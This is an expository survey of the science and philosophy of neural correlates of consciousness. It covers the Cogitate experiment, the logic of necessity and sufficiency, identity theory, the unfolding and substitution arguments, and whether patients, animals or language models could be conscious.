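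### Why many of Cogitate's tests concern necessity

A brain state s and an experience e can each be present or absent. The four possible combinations bear differently on the two claims a theorist might make.

| Brain state | Experience | "s is sufficient for e" | "s is necessary for e" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | e | Compatible | Compatible |
| s | not e | Refuted | Compatible |
| not s | e | Compatible | Refuted |
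| not s | not e | Compatible | Compatible |

All the pictures in the Cogitate experiment were easy to see, so the researchers could assume that participants were conscious of them and check whether the predicted brain activity was present. When a picture vanished, for example, people saw a blank screen without the expected burst of activity in prefrontal cortex. An experience that occurs without the predicted brain state refutes the claim that the state is necessary for it. Fink makes this point about the project, and Ferrante and colleagues themselves say their approach assesses whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary.

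Chalmers's definition of an NCC doesn't require the brain state to be necessary for the experience, so a prefrontal burst might be enough to make someone conscious of a picture even if other brain states can do so too. The missing burst still counts against workspace theory in its current form, because its supporters had predicted a burst with every such change in experience. To test whether a burst is sufficient, researchers would have to look for bursts without the experience, and they can't find any in an experiment where people clearly see every picture.

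The decoding results have some bearing on sufficiency. If prefrontal cortex is in the same state when a person sees a face turned left and a face turned right, then that state is like s₂ in the example above and can't suffice for seeing either orientation. But a decoder's failure doesn't prove that the states were the same. In the fMRI data, between 34% and 55% of prefrontal voxels gave positive evidence that orientation information was absent, and between 1% and 9% gave evidence that it was present. The evidence from the rest was inconclusive.

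Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict on the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, since several theories share the predictions about prefrontal cortex and the back of the brain. The consortium has released its recordings, including the MEG data described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so anyone can now try another analysis. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from many more single neurons in animals than in people, but animals can't describe what they see.

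### What a correct prediction establishes

A failed prediction can refute a mapping if the measurements are sound and the researcher does not change the grain or the conditions afterwards. A successful prediction is weaker evidence because rival hypotheses may predict the same result, as they do in the V1 studies. To choose between them, researchers need cases where the hypotheses predict different results, as they can in binocular rivalry.

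Predicting new kinds of data is stronger evidence for a mapping than predicting more trials of the same kind. The dream decoders were trained on waking vision and worked in sleep, and Bannert and Bartels's decoder worked on people whose colour responses were not in its training data. A decoder that had learned only patterns specific to one person or one kind of experiment would have failed these tests.

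A reliable prediction may be enough for a doctor even if nobody can explain it. Fink compares this to predicting a birth from the dark line that often appears on a pregnant woman's abdomen. The line can't be used to predict the colour of the baby's hair. Similarly, the complexity index can justify further tests or closer attention to a patient, but it doesn't show what the patient feels.

Accurate decoding also doesn't show that the brain uses the information the decoder finds. An fMRI decoder works with changes in blood oxygen across thousands of voxels, and no neuron receives that pattern as an input. Horikawa and Kamitani add that classifiers often obscure what made the patterns distinguishable. Supporters of IIT similarly distinguish what an outside observer can decode from what the system specifies for itself, which is why Ferrante and colleagues did not treat the decoding prediction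 as critical for that theory.

Comparing a decoder's mistakes with a person's can help show whether the brain uses the signal the decoder picks up. Suppose the person and the decoder each misjudge a faint colour on 20% of trials with identical stimuli. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4% of trials. If they are wrong together much more often, the decoder may be picking up a signal that the person's judgement depends on, or one that varies with it.

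Changing neural activity gives stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it can test whether the brain uses that activity. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated small groups of neurons in area MT while monkeys judged which way dots were moving. When they stimulated neurons that responded most to a particular direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. This is good evidence that monkeys use activity in MT to judge motion, but it doesn't show whether the stimulation changed what the monkeys saw or only what they chose.

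## What successful prediction would leave undecided

Suppose researchers had a mapping from the state of a healthy adult's brain that predicted, without error, everything the person would report about their experience, even when researchers stimulated or silenced part of the brain. Nobody is close to having such a mapping, but imagining one helps separate the questions that better experiments could answer from those that would remain even if every experiment succeeded.

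### Correlation and identity

A perfect mapping would show that a certain type of brain state and an experience of red always occur together. Philosophers who disagree about how the two are related could all have predicted this.

| View | How the experience is related to the brain state | Why they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | They are the same thing | Nothing can occur without itself |
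| Emergentism | The experience is a further feature that arises from the brain state and may affect the brain in turn | A basic law of nature |
| Dual-aspect view | Both are aspects of one underlying thing | The underlying thing always has both aspects |
| Epiphenomenalism | The brain state causes the experience, which causes nothing | A basic law of nature |

Supervenience, the claim that experience never differs without a physical difference, does not belong in the table. People who hold any of the four views can accept it, and, as Jaegwon Kim pointed out, it does not explain why the claim is true.

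Experiments could count against the version of emergentism in which experiences affect neurons in ways that ordinary physics cannot explain. If that version were true, physiologists should sometimes find a neuron firing when its inputs and chemistry do not explain why. The other views in the table predict no such firing, so finding none would not help us choose among them.

According to epiphenomenalism, experiences cause nothing, so an experience of red does not cause a person to say "red". The brain state causes both the experience and the word, and the person would have said "red" even without the experience. Epiphenomenalists can still trust reports if they assume that the law connecting brain states with experiences holds, but they cannot use reports to check that law.

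Smart preferred identity because it needs fewer laws. Christopher Hill in 1991, and later Brian McLaughlin, argued that identity is also the best explanation of the correlations. If Clark Kent and Superman always have the same height, weight and fingerprints, the best explanation is that they are one man. In 2005 Kim replied that an identity cannot explain a correlation at all:

1. Suppose that pain is brain process N.
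2. It is trivially true that whenever someone is in pain, they are in pain.
3. Because pain is N, we can replace the second "in pain" with "undergoing N". Whenever someone is in pain, they are undergoing N.

Assuming that an experience is identical to a brain state lets us derive their correlation, but only by restating the trivial fact that the brain state occurs whenever it occurs. If the identity is true, the experience and the brain state are one thing, so there is no correlation between two things to explain.

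Kim seems right that an identity removes the question instead of answering it. That is still an advantage, because emergentists and epiphenomenalists have to accept at least one law that nothing explains. But Smart had already claimed this advantage, and a philosopher with a separate reason to think that experience is not physical may be willing to accept an extra law. More correlations would not settle the dispute, because both sides already expect them. Settling it would take an argument that the separate reason fails or that it is strong enough to justify the law.

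### Kinds of sufficiency

Chalmers's definition of an NCC requires a brain state to be sufficient for an experience. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, distinguish three things this could mean:

- X is logically sufficient for Y if having X without Y would be a contradiction. Being a bachelor is logically sufficient for being unmarried.
- X is metaphysically sufficient for Y if the nature of the things involved guarantees Y. Filling a glass with H₂O is metaphysically sufficient for filling it with water, although chemists had to discover this.
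- X is physically sufficient for Y if the regularities of nature guarantee Y. Heating a copper rod is physically sufficient for making it longer, but perhaps the laws of nature could have been different.

A perfect mapping from brain states to experiences would support only the claim that brain states are physically sufficient for experiences, because every experiment takes place under the actual laws of nature. If brain states were logically sufficient, researchers could work out which experience goes with a state by reasoning alone. Identity theorists believe that brain states are also metaphysically sufficient for experiences, whereas dualists like Chalmers do not. Owen and Guta recommend defining NCCs by physical sufficiency, which keeps the definition neutral between theories of consciousness.

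*On the various neural correlates of consciousness* points out that correlation alone also does not distinguish the neural substrate of an experience from its prerequisites and consequences. Seeing a face might require attention beforehand and leave a memory afterwards, so neural activity related to all three would show up in the same scans.

Interventions can separate some of these processes. If researchers block storage of the memory and the person still reports the face immediately, the storage was probably a consequence of seeing it. This test does not work for a process that the report depends on, because blocking it stops the report whether or not the experience continues.

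It is harder to tell a cause of an experience from a constituent of it. Striking a match causes a flame, while the burning gas constitutes it. A cause can end before its effect begins, but a constituent has to last as long as what it constitutes. So if some brain activity stopped and the experience continued, the activity was not a constituent. But an epiphenomenalist can hold that a brain state causes an experience instantly and sustains it for exactly as long as the state lasts, and no measurement of timing could distinguish this view from the view that the brain state is the experience.

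### The unfolding argument

Tests of the mapping rely on reports, or on behaviour that researchers have matched with reports. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this to object to causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. These theories include IIT and Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which people become conscious of what they see when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. A network with such loops is called recurrent, and one in which signals travel only one way is called feedforward.

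Two small devices show how a recurrent system can be "unfolded" into a feedforward one. Each detects whether a lamp flashes at each of three successive moments and outputs whether the number of flashes was odd or even. The recurrent device has a single unit that starts in the off state and switches at every flash. It needs a loop because its next state depends on its present one. The feedforward device has three units in a row. The first is on if the lamp flashed at the first moment. The second copies the first unit's state, but reverses it if the lamp flashed at the second moment. The third copies the second unit's state, but reverses it if the lamp flashed at the third moment.

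Suppose there is a flash, then nothing, then another flash. The single unit, which has a loop, is on after the first two steps and off after the third. The three units, which have no loop, are on, on and off respectively. Both devices output "even", and they give the same answer as each other for all eight possible sequences.

Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on people's reports.
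2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot use brain activity to decide in advance who is conscious, because how brain activity gives rise to consciousness is what they want to find out.

If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the feedforward system can be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, Doerig and colleagues say, no evidence could show that they are wrong.

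In one example, surgeons replace the recurrent part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person still says that the rain sounds like music. In another, a system reports seeing a cat although IIT implies that it is experiencing the smell of ham.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain. Integrated information is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain, but after a fixed delay each input leads to each output with the same probability in both. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs could therefore never tell them apart, however many trials were run. By recording one unit inside the network, the observer could identify it with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The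 recording would still not show whether either network feels anything.

Even if the argument is correct, the mapping can still be used to predict what people experience. Doerig and colleagues accept that causal structure may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. A feedforward network usually needs many more neurons than a recurrent one to do the same job, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will have recurrent connections whether or not they matter for experience.

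### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument to nearly every theory that predicts experience from what happens inside a system:

1. An experiment produces internal data, such as a brain scan, and a report, such as a button press. The theory predicts an experience from the internal data, and the experimenter infers an experience from the report.
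2. Assume that the theory is informative, so that for any internal data there are other possible data from which it would predict an incompatible experience.
3. Assume that reports and internal data are independent, so that two systems could give the same report but have these two different sets of internal data.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems, because their reports are the same.
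5. The theory predicts incompatible experiences, so at least one prediction conflicts with the inference.
6. This holds for every possible report. Therefore either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

Suppose that an experimenter takes a correct report from either flash-counting device as a sign of experience, and that a theory requires a loop for experience.

| Device | Report | Inferred from the report | Predicted by the theory |
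|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with a loop | "even" | Conscious | Conscious |
| Three units in a row | "even" | Conscious | Not conscious |

The table also shows a weakness in the last step. Kleiner and Hoel assume that the system giving a report makes no difference to whether the inference from it is correct. Someone could hold that the report is a sign of experience in the first device but not in the second, and the theory would then be right about both.

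A theorist could avoid the mismatch by dropping the assumption that reports and internal data are independent. If a theory implies that people are conscious of exactly the information they can report, its predictions will match their reports in every experiment. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to refute by experiment.

A physicist can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and temperature with another, then check whether a theory relates the two correctly. Consciousness researchers have no separate instrument for measuring experience, because a person's report of experience is itself a physical event produced by the brain they are studying.

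### Whose reports count

Many critics think that the unfolding argument proves too much. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) point out that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wiring can. A program can add 7 to a number and then subtract 7 before starting its real work, and nobody could tell from the output. Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a robot now called Blockhead that looks up its replies in a gigantic table of sensible continuations for every possible conversation. If theories about wiring are unscientific because behaviour doesn't reveal the wiring, then theories about algorithms are unscientific too. That would rule out much of cognitive science, including the functionalist theories that Doerig and colleagues favour.

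In a reply to critics, Doerig's group argued that a lookup table can count as a global workspace if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues answer that the table and the workspace are different algorithms. Treating them as the same because they behave alike is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism.

Another reply is that the weight of a report depends on who gives it. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that healthy adults can check reports against their own experience, but that this check is missing for the substituted system. Usher and colleagues would trust a report only if the subject isn't hiding anything, the link from experience to speech is working, and the subject resembles us in relevant ways. A feedforward robot fails the last condition. They suggest that researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt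 feedback in their own brains and notice whether their experience changes.

Such an experiment could give good evidence about ordinary human vision, but it would not reproduce the disputed case, because a pulse that makes a sight disappear also changes what the person reports. The auditory implant removes the loops and leaves every report the same, including the person's sincere claim that they can still hear. Both sides know in advance what the person will say, as with Chalmers's dancing qualia.

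Kleiner and Hoel object to restricting the evidence to humans, because if a theory implied that a complex animal felt no pain, we would have to ignore the animal's behaving as if it did. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if IIT is true, experience makes no difference to anything measurable, so we can't trust reports about it. Yet IIT starts from what people report about their own experience. A supporter of IIT could answer that in an ordinary brain, the structure that constitutes the experience also helps to produce the report. Experience and report would then match in people, even if an engineer could build a system in which they didn't.

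*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) correctly points out that unfolding preserves a system's inputs and outputs but not its mechanism. Doerig and colleagues never disputed this, but they deny that anyone could find out whether the difference in mechanism affects experience.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) has since extended the substitution argument to functionalist theories. Any task a computer can do has a shortest program that does it. A theory might make different predictions about consciousness for that program and the brain's own, even though their outputs are the same. If it instead makes the same prediction for every program that does the task, its predictions depend only on inputs and outputs, and no report can ever contradict them.

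Hoel concludes that language models whose connections stay fixed during use are not conscious, because a lookup table could replace them and no informative theory could count a lookup table as conscious. Hoel openly assumes that a true and informative theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that nobody could test whether these models are conscious.

Hoel thinks humans escape the dilemma because they never stop learning. A fixed lookup table could replace a brain that changes with each experience only if the table also received a record of everything that had happened so far. Hoel argues that the table would then be doing a different task. But Blockhead works this way, by looking up the whole conversation so far, and someone talking to it would notice no difference.

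More behavioural data cannot settle this dispute, because the systems are designed to behave alike. Recordings of their internal activity can show how they differ. To decide whether the difference matters for consciousness, researchers need a theory tested on people and an argument that it still applies when the wiring changes.

### Experience without access

People can report only what they have access to, in Block's sense. If people can have phenomenal consciousness without access, a mapping could predict every report and still be wrong about what they experience.

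In Sperling's letter experiment, for example, one mapping might assign a person's brain state an experience of twelve definite letters, while another might assign it an experience of four definite letters and eight blurs. If both mappings also predict which letters the person can name, they will predict the same reports.

Experiments that use eye movements in place of reports have the same problem, because researchers first have to match the eye movements with reports. Usher and colleagues point out that we sometimes don't need reports at all. If an attentive person looks at a clear picture, we can assume that they see it, because we would. But that reasoning works only in easy cases, and Sperling's task isn't one, because people disagree about what they themselves experience in it.

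In 2007 Block proposed looking for the account that best fits both the psychological and the neural evidence. Suppose that feedback within the visual cortex accompanies every visual experience that people report, and that it sometimes occurs without the activity that makes information available for report. Block would take this as evidence of experience without access. A workspace theorist can reply that the feedback becomes conscious only when that other activity accompanies it. Both accounts fit the reported cases, so preferring one would require another reason, for example that it explains more about the experiences people report.

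### Is there a stream to map?

A mapping that covers all of waking life seems to need an experience for each moment. The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts question this in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026). They argue that the field is at an impasse because researchers assume that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

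The feeling that experience is continuous is hard to use as evidence against this. *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* compares William James with the Abhidharma, a body of Buddhist philosophy. Both describe each mental state as arising from earlier ones. James held that people feel their consciousness to be continuous even across breaks such as sleep. If so, shorter breaks during the day might also go unnoticed.

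If Fallon and Pitts are right, researchers who pair every moment of a brain recording with an experience are sometimes pairing brain activity with an experience that didn't occur. The idea of a mapping would still hold, because Kleiner's category "none of the above" could include the moments without experience. But researchers would have to identify those moments, and asking people is a poor method because the question may itself start an experience.

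If researchers found a brain signal that accompanied every reported experience and was missing for long stretches of waking life, this would support Fallon and Pitts. However, someone who believes that waking experience is a continuous stream could reply that the signal marks noticing or remembering an experience rather than having one.

### Infants, patients, animals and machines

Chalmers's definition covers a normally functioning brain under stated conditions, and the perfect mapping was tested only on healthy adults. Suppose that in all of them, seeing something involves both feedback within the visual cortex and a broadcast to the prefrontal cortex. A mapping based on the feedback and another based on the broadcast would make the same predictions for these adults. Their predictions would differ for a patient who has the feedback but not the broadcast, and the patient may be unable to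 say which is right.

Owen and Guta use the example of an unresponsive patient to show that a doctor cannot draw a conclusion about such a patient from the neural correlates alone. The doctor also needs a theory, such as IIT or global neuronal workspace theory, and these two may give different answers. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Albantakis similarly distinguishes two readings of workspace theory. The cautious reading holds that broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, while the ambitious one treats it as evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs. Successful prediction in healthy adults would directly support only the cautious reading.

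More data could help with patients, because some recover and describe what they remember. Infants learn to speak too late to report what being a newborn was like. Researchers can appeal to shared ancestry and similar brains when studying other mammals. That evidence is weaker for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago.

Usher and colleagues want to test theories on humans first. They also mention a strategy based on signs that tend to occur together. Doctors once recognised hepatitis by fever and jaundice, then looked for its biological cause, and could eventually diagnose it in people without the usual symptoms. Signs of consciousness might lead researchers to an underlying mechanism in the same way. The comparison is limited because doctors could find the disease itself by examining the liver of a person without jaundice, whereas finding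 the mechanism in an octopus would not show directly that the octopus felt anything.

Artificial systems resemble us least, and their words are poor evidence of consciousness because, as He and colleagues note, a system trained on human text will reproduce the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it is not. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as doing things or performing functions, which covers every capacity that cognitive scientists can measure. On that definition, nothing a machine could do would count as evidence of consciousness. Yet researchers rely on one such capacity, naming a colour, when they match human brain states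 with experiences.

### The explanatory gap

Even if we knew exactly which brain state goes with pain, we could still ask why that state hurts. In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap. Chemistry can explain why water is liquid at room temperature and why it boils, and no further question then remains about why H₂O has those properties. Neuroscience might likewise explain why someone burned by a stove winces, complains and avoids the stove afterwards, but it is much less clear how it could explain why the burn feels like anything.

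A good theory could explain why experiences are related as they are. For example, if colour experiences and brain states have the same structure, we can explain why orange looks more like red than like green. But we would still not know why brain states with that structure come with any experience at all.

Some identity theorists reply that nobody can explain why a thing is itself. If pain is process N, asking why N feels like pain makes no more sense than asking why Clark Kent is Superman. But the question about pain is harder to dismiss, and in 1990 Brian Loar offered a reason. We can think about pain by feeling or remembering it, and about N by studying the brain, but no reasoning takes us from one way of thinking to the other. We would therefore sense a gap even if pain and N were the same thing. If Loar is right, the gap is not evidence for or against identity, because dualists also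 expect it and attribute it to a basic law of nature.

Daniel Dennett and other sceptics think the real task is to explain why people believe there is a gap. The perfect mapping would help with this because it would predict everything people report about their experience, including their claim that science can never explain why pain hurts. Researchers could trace that claim back to the brain processes that produce it. For Dennett, this would leave nothing more to explain. Hoel objects that theories of this sort risk becoming trivial, because they explain people's claims to be conscious instead of consciousness itself. Chalmers also thinks that explaining what people say about pain leaves out why it hurts.
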